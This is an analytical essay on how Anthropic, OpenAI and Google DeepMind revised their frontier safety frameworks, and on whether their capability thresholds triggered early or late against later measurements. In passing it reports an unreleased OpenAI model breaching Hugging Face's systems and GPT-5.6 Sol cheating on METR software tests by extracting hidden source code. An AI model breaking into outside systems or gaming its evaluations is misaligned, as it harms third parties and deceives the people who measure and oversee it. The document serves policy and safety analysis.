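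This account is plausible, but it doesn't settle why the ASL-4 targets failed to motivate people. They were very hard, but Anthropic had also never properly defined them. Precise targets might have produced more urgency even if they were just as hard. The account covers only a few goals at one company, and Karnofsky sorted them after he knew how they had turned out. He says that the jailbreak goal was achievable, "at least, it turned out". If Anthropic had promised in 2023 only what it was sure it could do, it might have left that goal out.

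A larger problem with choosing goals because they are achievable is that a company can meet them all and still have a model that is too dangerous to release. The old policy started from the safeguards that would make a model's risk low, and Karnofsky accepts that the two approaches are incompatible. He would answer that the company should disclose such a danger in the risk reports required by version 3.0, and that it can be more honest in them if a bad finding doesn't automatically force it to stop.

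### Two readings of ASL-3 security

Karnofsky gives the ASL-3 security standard as an example of a target that people inside Anthropic understood in two ways. Some staff thought it meant that even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access to the model weights should be unable to steal them, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time the company had. Others thought the standard did not cover sophisticated insiders. On that reading, he thinks the company probably met it even without one of its main projects, which limited how much data could leave its systems.

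The text gave some support to the stricter reading. Until May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. That month, Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards and amended a footnote in version 2.2 to exclude all sophisticated insiders, which it called a minor revision. The change cleared up the confusion by choosing the easier reading just as the standard came into use. Defenders can say that the stricter reading was never practical, but outsiders still can't easily distinguish such a clarification from a company lowering a standard it could not meet.

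Karnofsky also worries that the focus on protecting weights displaced ordinary security work. He thinks the policy did good by leading Anthropic to hire more security staff, but had mixed results in leading it to concentrate on a few measures against theft of the weights. There were "a lot of little things" to improve across the company that would have helped against many kinds of attack, and he suspects that Anthropic neglected some of them. He accepts part of the blame because he had argued for the emphasis on weights.

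The problem was probably more with attention than with planning. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan for ASL-3 security that included many ordinary measures, such as keeping employees' devices up to date, listing all the software in use and buying hardware safely. It also included measures designed specifically to protect model weights, such as requiring several people to approve access. Karnofsky complains that in practice a handful of measures got most of the focus.

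Anthropic's earlier testimony was more positive. In May 2024, when about 8% of its employees worked on security or related areas, Anthropic said that the policy's threat models and targets had been especially valuable in helping its security team prioritize. Both accounts could be right, because a target can focus a team on the wrong work. But Karnofsky says only that the requirement may have displaced other work, and he gives no figures. His account is a reasonable hypothesis about the harm a badly chosen requirement can do, but fairly weak evidence that the harm occurred.

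### Why the later levels seemed out of reach

Anthropic's old policy was vague about ASL-4 and ASL-5, but people generally took it to require protection against state-backed attackers. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have that protection ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

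Both he and Anthropic cite a report by RAND, a research organisation, on securing model weights. RAND describes a series of security levels, including SL5, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions. RAND says SL5 is "currently not possible" and "will likely require assistance from the national security community". If RAND is right, no developer could honestly promise to reach SL5 on its own, however much it spent.

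However, it isn't clear that the next step of Anthropic's policy required SL5. Williams and Freund match the old ASL-4 security standard with RAND's Security Level 4, which is one step below SL5 but still meant to prevent theft by states. RAND's statement shows that the top of the scale was out of reach, but not that ASL-4 was. The old policy also didn't strictly require the impossible. Anthropic could always have complied by pausing, but according to Karnofsky, it could not meet the standard and also keep up with its competitors. He says he didn't think a slowdown would be good for Anthropic on the merits unless the rest of the industry behaved similarly.

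Some of this was foreseeable. In 2023, Karnofsky thought that securing model weights against states would be unachievable if very powerful AI arrived soon. He supported the requirement anyway because he wanted people to agree that such security was desirable and start working towards it. He assumed that companies would push back against requirements they could not meet. A commenter on his post, who describes his computer security background as amateur, says that he repeatedly told Anthropic employees that the ASL-4 commitments were unachievable, and that nearly all of them dismissed this.

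If the commenter remembers this correctly, the commitment was unworkable and its drafters had good reason to suspect so at the time. That weakens the claim that nobody could have known. It weakens the case for changing the commitment less, since a company should fix its mistakes whether or not they were foreseeable. It is also a reason to have outsiders check the company's next commitments before it makes them.

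Karnofsky says he had not expected people to treat the policy as hard commitments that would be very difficult to revise. Anthropic published the rewrite about a year after he first pushed for it, and he wishes the process had been much faster. His experience is evidence that a company may find it slow and painful to change its policy even when it has the formal power to do so at any time.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported

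OpenAI gave much less detail when it restructured its framework in April 2025. It said it had drawn on its own testing, outside experts and "lessons from the field", but listed no commitments that it had broken or found unworkable. Its most specific reason was that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needed automated tests that could keep up. This fits the living-document argument well, because the way companies improve their models had changed since 2023.

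OpenAI also decided to track a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It moved persuasion out of the framework and into other policies. Five months later, Flynn and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind was adding harmful manipulation to its framework, in an update they said incorporated lessons from earlier versions. The two categories overlap a lot, though they are not identical. The companies evidently drew different conclusions from experience, which is a reason to be wary when a developer cites lessons without saying what they were.

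Google DeepMind's first revision mostly filled gaps. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) recommended a security level for each capability threshold, which the company had left open in 2024, and introduced a more consistent procedure for approving safeguards before release. The company had used the framework to evaluate Gemini 2.0, but it can't have had much experience of working under the first version, since it had aimed only to have it in operation by early 2025.

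Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) was more explicit about the limits of the company's knowledge. It said that the company could not always anticipate the right safeguards for models beyond the current frontier, and might choose them only when a model reached the relevant level. Anthropic made a similar complaint that fixed lists of future controls are too rigid. Google DeepMind also promised to assess at least once a year how well it had followed the framework, but the assessment goes to its own governance bodies, and the company did not promise to publish a review like Anthropic's.

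OpenAI's next reason for revising its framework was an actual incident. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the breach and the preliminary findings about Astra had made it more urgent to strengthen monitoring and containment throughout training. The company's 2025 framework required adequate safeguards before release for a model at the High level, and required them during development as well only for a model at the Critical level. The breach is a good reason to revisit that distinction and supports a stricter framework. Outsiders can also verify it much more easily than an employee's account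 of misplaced effort.

The three companies agree most clearly about competition. Google DeepMind called security a "collective-action problem" in 2025, because one developer's protections help much less if others leave similar models exposed. In 2026 it recommended RAND's Security Level 4 for models that could fully automate the work of its AI research teams, but said that the whole field would have to adopt it. OpenAI's 2025 clause about rivals reflects the same concern, which Anthropic made central to its rewrite. The problem may well be real. Still, each company would save money and time if people accepted that it should not have to act alone, so their agreement is weaker evidence than Anthropic's admission that it could not establish its own safety buffer.

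## How the first capability thresholds compare with later measurements

Anthropic's account of its first policy comes from people who had to work under it. Researchers have since measured what models can do in biology, autonomy, AI research and hacking, and their results provide a partly independent check on where the companies set their thresholds.

A threshold is on time if it triggers about when the risk appears, with enough time left to put safeguards in place. It can also trigger too early, while models are still harmless, or too late, when the risk is already present. Often no one can tell which of these has happened.

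### Why thresholds are hard to score

Scoring a threshold requires knowing when it triggered and when the risk appeared. Companies usually announce the trigger, but it is much harder to find out when the risk appeared, because the frameworks cover catastrophes that haven't happened, and a serious risk of catastrophe can exist for years before anything goes wrong.

If a model raised the yearly chance of a biological catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, that would be a terrible change, but the chance of a year without a catastrophe would fall only from 99.9% to 99%. Observers would need about 330 years without a catastrophe before the evidence favoured the lower risk over the higher one by twenty to one.

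Safeguards also make the evidence harder to interpret. If a company filters dangerous requests and nobody builds a weapon with its model's help, the filters may have stopped an attack, or nobody may have attempted one. Researchers can test models with the filters switched off, but what people manage in a test may differ from what a determined attacker would manage. So almost all the evidence is about capability rather than harm.

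### Biology and the grey zone

Anthropic first applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, although it had "not yet determined" whether the model's capabilities required them. It had ruled out that need for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but warned that a model in the near future might be different. Anthropic said it would keep testing Claude Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the safeguards if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

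Anthropic called this a proactive decision that its policy allowed, but by its own summary of the policy, it had little choice. The policy required the stricter safeguards for any model that had reached a threshold or that the company had not shown to be sufficiently far below one.

A model in this position is in the grey zone, meaning that it has started to pass quick tests, such as exam questions about viruses, but no one has stronger evidence that it is safe or dangerous. Failing these tests is good evidence that a model is safe, because a model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to guide a beginner through the laboratory work. But a model that passes isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may know the textbook answers and still be little help to someone at a laboratory bench. Showing that it is dangerous takes slower evidence, ideally a trial in which people attempt the work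 with and without the model.

Under Anthropic's rule, safeguards became due at the near edge of the grey zone rather than at the written threshold. Better tests let a company show for longer that its models are safe, so the safeguards become due closer to the real danger. With poor tests, the company has to pay for safeguards it may not need. It seems sensible for the company to bear that expense, since it is the one that can improve the tests.

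OpenAI soon took a similar step. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it described how it was strengthening its safeguards. In July it rated its ChatGPT agent High as a precaution, again without having shown that the system had reached the threshold.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on whether these decisions came too early is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant laboratory techniques. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models included Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic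 had activated ASL-3. The filters that normally block dangerous answers were off, including the main protection that ASL-3 had added to Opus 4.

The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use.

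Only 4 of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). On the cell-growing task alone, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. That difference could be due to chance, though it was clearer among people who attended nearly every session. The group with models also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The researchers later pooled the results across tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

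This is at most weak evidence that ASL-3 came too early for Claude Opus 4, because the trial was so small. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish the core tasks. At the success rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By a standard calculation, a 90% chance of detecting a doubling would require roughly 400 people in each group, about five times as many as they had.

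The trial's results are also hard to apply to a real attacker. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified the DNA task, so even the participants who succeeded had not shown that they could carry out a whole project. On the other hand, 40% of those with access to models never uploaded an image, and someone better at using models might have got more help from them. An attacker could also take longer than eight weeks or use a newer model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

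Anthropic's threshold refers to models that "significantly" help someone, but the company never specified how much help counts as significant, and a larger trial would not settle that. If significant help means tripling the chance of success, the trial roughly rules it out for a typical task of this kind with the models of mid-2025. If it means raising the chance by half, the best estimate is just below that level and the interval extends well to either side of it. People who accept all the trial's results could therefore still disagree about whether the threshold had triggered too early.

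In a companion study to the trial, biology experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. They overestimated both completion rates, and overestimated the difference between them even more. If the biosecurity experts Anthropic consulted about its own threshold have similar intuitions, thresholds based on such consultations may tend to be early.

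Anthropic's position was not much clearer by February 2026, when it reported that the laboratory trial it had supported was also ambiguous. By then it distinguished between models that help people make known chemical or biological weapons and models that help them make new ones. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company used its August risk report to raise its rating of the risk from known weapons, though no higher than "low", after discovering an eleven-month gap in its filters. It did not raise its rating for new weapons. These ratings describe the risk that remains with safeguards in place, so a low rating doesn't show that a model would be harmless without them. The gap makes it slightly less likely that the filters alone explain why nobody has carried out an attack, though how much less depends on the gap's size.

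### Tasks that take an expert two to eight hours

Anthropic's autonomy threshold is easier to compare with later measurements because it included numbers. In 2023 the company planned to act when a model could pass at least half of a set of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and later versions of the policy kept that range as a checkpoint. METR measures something similar. It gives models a large set of software tasks, times people on the same tasks or estimates how long they would take, and calculates how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

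In January, METR (2026) published revised estimates for models released up to the end of 2025. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

| Model | Released | Time horizon in hours | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.8 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.7 | 1.0 to 2.8 |
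| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 3.6 | 2.0 to 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 | 5 to 66 |

On these estimates, the best models passed the two-hour end of the range in April 2025 and the eight-hour end in February 2026. Both dates are approximate. METR had estimated 94 minutes for o3 using its older set of tasks, which would move the two-hour date to August, when GPT-5 was released. The eight-hour date could be earlier or later, because the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 includes eight hours and the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 includes values as low as five.

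Anthropic's policy applies only to its own models, which reached two hours somewhat later. METR's older method put Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 122 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 was well past two hours in November. Anthropic's models may have passed through the whole range in about five months. That is shorter than the six-month testing interval the company adopted in 2024, so a company that tested only at that interval could have run no tests while its models were in the range.

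Anthropic's own test could have triggered before the dates in the table, perhaps months before, because METR uses a stricter standard of success. METR's horizon is the length of task that a model completes on half its attempts. Anthropic's 2023 test required only one success in ten tries, so a model that succeeded a tenth of the time would usually pass. A model with a horizon well below two hours could therefore have triggered Anthropic's threshold.

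The time horizons also depend on choices that have little to do with the models. When METR moved its tests to different software but kept the tasks the same, its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes and its estimate for o3 fell from 94 to 78. Some of this change is noise. METR also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

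The measurements become much less useful beyond eight hours. METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* explains. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to measure, because its horizon was 11.3 hours or over 270 hours depending on how METR treated its attempts to cheat. METR (2026) describes one case in which the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. If Anthropic had set its threshold at tasks that take an expert two weeks, nobody could have reliably measured in 2026 whether a model had reached it.

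The threshold was meant to give early warning of models that could copy themselves and keep running without human help. Long horizons on software tasks are weak evidence of that ability. Lee points out that METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and easy to check, while real work often involves other people and changing goals. METR added more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the update as evidence that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. One task was to design a new test for AI models. METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

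Models therefore probably reached the two-to-eight-hour threshold well before they posed the danger it was meant to signal. Anthropic intended some of this gap, because it wanted a warning while there was still time to act. A warning more than a year ahead is about right if the company's safeguards take two years to prepare, but earlier than it intended if they take only a few months.

### The pace of AI research

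Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends more on how quickly the company is improving its models than on what one model can do. Zinner describes two ways to reach it under the current policy. A model could become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or the company could "observe or expect" that it will make as much progress in one year as it would normally make in two. In the second case, automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

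Anthropic had already found an earlier version of this threshold hard to rule out for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report in May and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion about the level of risk. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also thought Anthropic had missed the possibility that research could speed up substantially before models could automate all of it.

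By August, models were scoring near the top of Anthropic's best tests of research tasks, so those tests could no longer distinguish between them. The company relied more on its rate of progress and reported that research had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2". METR saw the unredacted report and calculated that the company's figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

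The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure. METR's review was part of a wider assessment, for which its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, and its results were very uncertain. The company's benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's overall best guess was that progress had doubled, but the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* The answer also depends on which models one counts. Outsiders who looked only at released models could reasonably conclude that little had changed, because the steeper trend became clear only with several models that Anthropic had kept internal.

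Even a precise measure of speed would not show whether the threshold had been met, because the threshold also requires that AI caused a substantial part of the acceleration. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it, and METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes would show other developers how to go faster. He also said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

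Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. If that were accurate and productivity alone determined progress, progress would have sped up far more than twofold. Either people overestimate how much the models help, or other parts of the work slow research down. This is a good reason for Anthropic to define its threshold by progress rather than productivity.

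Anthropic announced on November 10 that it had met the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR had already concluded from the report and the policy that the company appeared to have crossed it. If METR's more worrying reading of the July data is right, Anthropic recognised this almost four months late. The company's own filings partly support this. On October 26 it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

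Anthropic may still have put the threshold in the right place despite the late announcement, since METR still considered the risk from the July models low. The evidence for a faster trend comes from models that are already finished, so a company that waits for it will always act late. One remedy is to let the company's forecasts count towards whether a threshold has been met, but outsiders can check a benchmark score much more easily than a forecast.

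### Hacking

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and 25 days later, on September 1, it concluded that Astra had. In biology, Anthropic still described its evidence as ambiguous nine months after releasing Claude Opus 4.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence that settled the question. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a newer test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

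Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

The evidence on cyber capabilities is far stronger than any in biology, because the tests closely resemble the feared harm. Experts can let a model attack real software on an isolated machine and see whether the attack works, whereas nobody can responsibly test a biological weapons threshold by asking novices to make a weapon. Deciding whether a model has crossed the cyber threshold still takes judgement, because OpenAI's definition requires working attacks on previously unknown flaws in "many" hardened critical systems, and its published examples cover only a few.

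The definition itself had improved since 2023. Under the beta framework, one of the two ways a model could reach Critical was to find and exploit unknown flaws across *all* software projects. Astra's results are impressive but come nowhere near showing that it could do this. If OpenAI had kept the old wording, it could have denied for much longer that a model had reached Critical in this way. This is the clearest case in which a 2023 threshold was probably too high, as thezvi complained at the time, and a revision made it trigger earlier.

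The current threshold worked fairly well as a guide to releasing models, because OpenAI identified Astra's abilities and delayed parts of its development and release while strengthening the safeguards. But it seems to have triggered late for controlling models during development, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, before the company had rated any model Critical. It is hard to tell from public evidence whether the earlier High rating came on time, but it can't have been very early if another model reached the next level only seven months later.

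### Whether the errors run in one direction

| Threshold | When it triggered | Main evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: help with chemical or biological weapons | May 2025, as a precaution | Trial by Hong and colleagues: success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, interval 0.74 to 2.62 | No one can tell; perhaps early |
| OpenAI: High in biology | July 2025, as a precaution | The same trial, which included OpenAI's models | No one can tell; perhaps early |
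| Anthropic: tasks of two to eight hours | Best models passed the range between April 2025 and February 2026, by METR's measure | Time horizons; poor results on tasks that need judgement | Probably early, partly by design |
| Anthropic: doubling the pace of AI progress | November 2026, based on expectations | METR's estimate of a doubling, range 1.3 to 3 | About on time, or up to four months late |
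| OpenAI: High in cybersecurity | February 2026 | Another model reached Critical seven months later | No one can tell; not very early |
| OpenAI: Critical in cybersecurity | September 2026 | Working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system | About on time for release, late for development |

The errors run in both directions. The biology and autonomy thresholds tend to trigger early, while Anthropic may have been late to recognise the acceleration of its own research, and OpenAI's original definition of Critical hacking would probably have triggered too late. This gives the second premise some support, but it doesn't support loosening all the thresholds. In biology and AI research, the larger problem is that the measurements are too uncertain to show which side of a threshold a model is on, and moving the threshold would not fix that.

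The table probably also understates how often thresholds trigger too late. If a threshold triggers too early, researchers can keep testing the model and finding it harmless, so evidence of the mistake builds up, but if it triggers too late, there may be no evidence until someone uses the model to do harm.

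## False alarms and avoided tests

A threshold that triggers too early produces false alarms. Supporters of revising the frameworks argue that false alarms make people less willing to act on later alarms, and that thresholds that are expensive to cross give companies a reason to avoid the tests that could trigger them.

### Why most alarms can be false

A test's false alarm rate is the share of harmless models that set it off. Even if this rate is fairly low, most alarms can be false when dangerous models are rare.

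Suppose developers test 1,000 models, 50 of which are dangerous. The test catches 90% of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 20% of the safe ones. It will raise 45 true alarms and 190 false ones, so only about 19% of the alarms will be true. This pattern is common. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, designers in almost all safety-related work set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible, and most of the resulting alarms are false.

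An alarm that is usually false can still be worth acting on. In the example, acting on every alarm makes sense if the harm from a dangerous model would cost more than about five times as much as the safeguards. A pass is also very informative, since only 5 of the 765 models that pass are dangerous.

The share of alarms that are true rises as dangerous models become more common. If half of the 1,000 models were dangerous, about 82% of the alarms would be true. A test that gave mostly false alarms for early models could therefore become reliable without anyone changing it, but people might have learned to ignore it by then.

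### Whether people stop responding

Researchers call this kind of learning the false alarm effect, or the cry-wolf effect. They have often looked for it in American tornado warnings, about three quarters of which are false alarms. Weather researchers usually report the false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that are false. In the example above, the false alarm rate is 20% but the false alarm ratio is 81%.

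The strongest evidence for a cry-wolf effect comes from tornado deaths and injuries. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that, other things being equal, they killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false alarm ratio. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

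That is a large effect, but the researchers counted casualties and did not observe whether people took shelter. They also found that longer advance warning saved about as many lives as fewer false alarms did. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to reduce false alarms. So even if false alarms lead to deaths, raising the threshold for a warning would not necessarily save lives.

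Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed residents of counties within a month of severe weather there and asked what they had done. People took less protective action where the false alarm ratio was higher. The estimates imply that a ratio ten percentage points higher reduced the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%.

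This is hard to explain, because people had little idea what the ratio was. About 65% of those surveyed rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10, although more than half of the warnings were false in most areas. Their ratings also did not predict what they did. People may have learned from experience without being able to report it, or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way. Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution about the result.

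A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect across four surveys with a total of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Neither the actual false alarm ratio in a person's county nor the number of warnings predicted whether they reported taking protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly *more* likely to report acting. The test was not very sensitive, though, because false alarms were common almost everywhere. The average ratio was about 87%, and roughly 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false.

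An experiment can avoid some of these problems because the researchers control the false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had students play the manager of a road maintenance company. Each night they could spend $1,000 on salting the roads or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. At those prices, salting is worthwhile when the chance of freezing is at least 20%. A computer aid recommended salting whenever the chance passed a threshold, which ranged from 10% to 40% depending on the student, so between 53% and 68% of its recommendations to salt were false alarms.

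Students made worse decisions when the false alarm rate was very high or very low. At a very low rate, the aid failed to recommend salting on many nights when it was worthwhile. But slightly reducing false alarms had no significant effect on how well students decided or how closely they followed the advice.

Telling students the probability of freezing as well helped much more. With the threshold at 20%, the expected cost of students' choices was about $1,050 a night when they saw only the recommendation and $991 when they also saw the probability. Following the advice every time would have cost $920. Most recommendations to salt were false alarms in every group, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to an aid that was usually right.

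Research on in-car warnings is also mixed. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people ignored the warning sounds whether or not the sounds were fairly reliable. But some earlier simulator studies found that drivers paid less attention to systems with more false alarms.

People may also tire of alarms for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Civil Response to Government Alerts Declines During Russian Invasion of Ukraine* used location data from 17 million mobile devices to study how civilians responded to more than 3,000 air alerts. People sought shelter quickly at first, but their response weakened over time, and changes in how well the alerts predicted attacks could not explain the decline. If something similar happened with AI, better calibration would not be enough to keep people responding to alarms.

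False alarms therefore probably reduce people's response in some settings, but the effect varies too much to apply an estimate from one setting to AI companies. There are also two reasons to expect a smaller effect at these companies. First, they have announced only a handful of crossed thresholds since 2023, so people have had little chance to tire of them. Second, an if-then commitment requires the company to act even if its staff doubt the alarm. False alarms would have to weaken the response more slowly, by making staff less careful about the tests or making the company want to drop the commitment.

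### Whether a pause would look like crying wolf

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky says he thinks that a company pausing alone in the grey zone would probably be counterproductive and "mostly be seen as crying wolf". In the political environment of early 2026, he expected such a pause to make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" while helping its competitors raise money and recruit staff. He also argues that a company proposing a general slowdown has more influence if it is at the front of the race. He accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but doubts that anyone could define them in advance.

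The cry-wolf research does little to support Karnofsky's claim. The cry-wolf effect depends on people learning that earlier alarms were false. In the grey zone, nobody can establish whether an alarm was false, and a first pause would come before the public had experienced any false alarms. Karnofsky is predicting how people would receive a costly action based on ambiguous evidence. He may well be right, but the tornado studies don't test that prediction.

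Williams and Freund take nearly the opposite view. They argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted others to act. A company that gives up revenue to raise an alarm has less obvious motive to exaggerate, which supports their view. But the signal is credible only if people believe the company is giving something up. Competitors could say it had fallen behind anyway, or was advertising how powerful its model was. Williams and Freund were also less worried than others about losing the pause commitment, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would keep it.

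People sometimes forgive an unnecessary precaution. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* describes an evacuation at the Caribbean volcano La Soufrière in 1976–77 that people later judged justified, even though the feared eruption did not follow. Failures to warn before eruptions at Nevado del Ruiz, Ontake and Whakaari brought lasting criticism. These are a few selected cases, and they differ from an AI pause because authorities can move everyone away from a volcano, while a company can pause only its own work.

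The nearest comparison in AI is Anthropic's precautionary use of ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI took a similar step two months later. This shows that a major competitor did not regard precautions on ambiguous evidence as absurd, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic's decision led to OpenAI's. But a pause would have been much more expensive, and Anthropic says that its ambiguous results did little to persuade governments.

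How a company describes its alarm may also matter. The volcano paper argues that people lose confidence fastest when they read alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing, and that openness about uncertainty can preserve credibility. Trainor and colleagues found that people also disagree about what a false alarm is. About 41% described it as a reasonable warning that did not come true, and 35% as a warning given without good cause. A company that announces "our model is dangerous" is more likely to be accused of warning without good cause than one that announces a 20% chance of danger and explains why that justifies waiting.

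Realistic probabilities are harder to give for AI catastrophes than for weather. LeClerc and Joslyn could tell students the chance of freezing because forecasters have long records of similar nights, and nobody has such records for AI catastrophes. Still, the students did best when they received both the probability and the recommendation. This suggests that companies should publish their uncertainty and keep the trigger, which fits the modest claim for revision better than the strong one.

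Even if Karnofsky is right about how people would react, a pause has another purpose, which is to stop the company itself from adding to the danger.

### When a developer would rather not test

A simple model shows when a company would have reason to avoid a test. The numbers are only for illustration.

The test costs *t* and gives a positive result with probability *q*. After a positive result, the developer must install safeguards that cost *S* and prevent harm the developer values at *H*. *H* includes whatever the developer cares about, such as other people's safety, its reputation and possible lawsuits. For simplicity, the test is always right.

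If an untested model counts as safe, a developer that skips the test spends nothing and averts no harm. Testing is worthwhile only when *q*(*H* − *S*) is greater than *t*. Suppose *q* is 0.2, *H* is 4 and *t* is 0.1. If the safeguards cost 1, the expected benefit of testing is 0.2 × (4 − 1) = 0.6, which is more than the cost of the test. If they cost 10, the expected benefit is 0.2 × (4 − 10) = −1.2, and the developer is better off skipping the test. With these numbers, the developer stops testing once the safeguards cost more than 3.5.

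Avoiding the test isn't always bad for society. If the harm to everyone is valued at only 4, spending 10 to prevent it would be wasteful. Avoidance becomes a problem when the developer ignores much of the harm to others. If the harm to everyone is valued at 30, safeguards that cost 10 are worthwhile, but a developer that values the harm at 4 will still avoid the test.

The incentive reverses if an untested model is treated as over the threshold. A developer that skips the test must then install the safeguards, so it averts the same harm whether or not it tests, and *H* doesn't affect the choice. Testing helps the developer because a negative result spares it the cost of unnecessary safeguards. Testing is worthwhile when (1 − *q*)*S* is greater than *t*. This table shows the developer's expected gain from testing, net of the test's cost.

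| Cost of safeguards | Untested model counts as safe | Untested model counts as over the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 10 | −1.3 | 7.9 |

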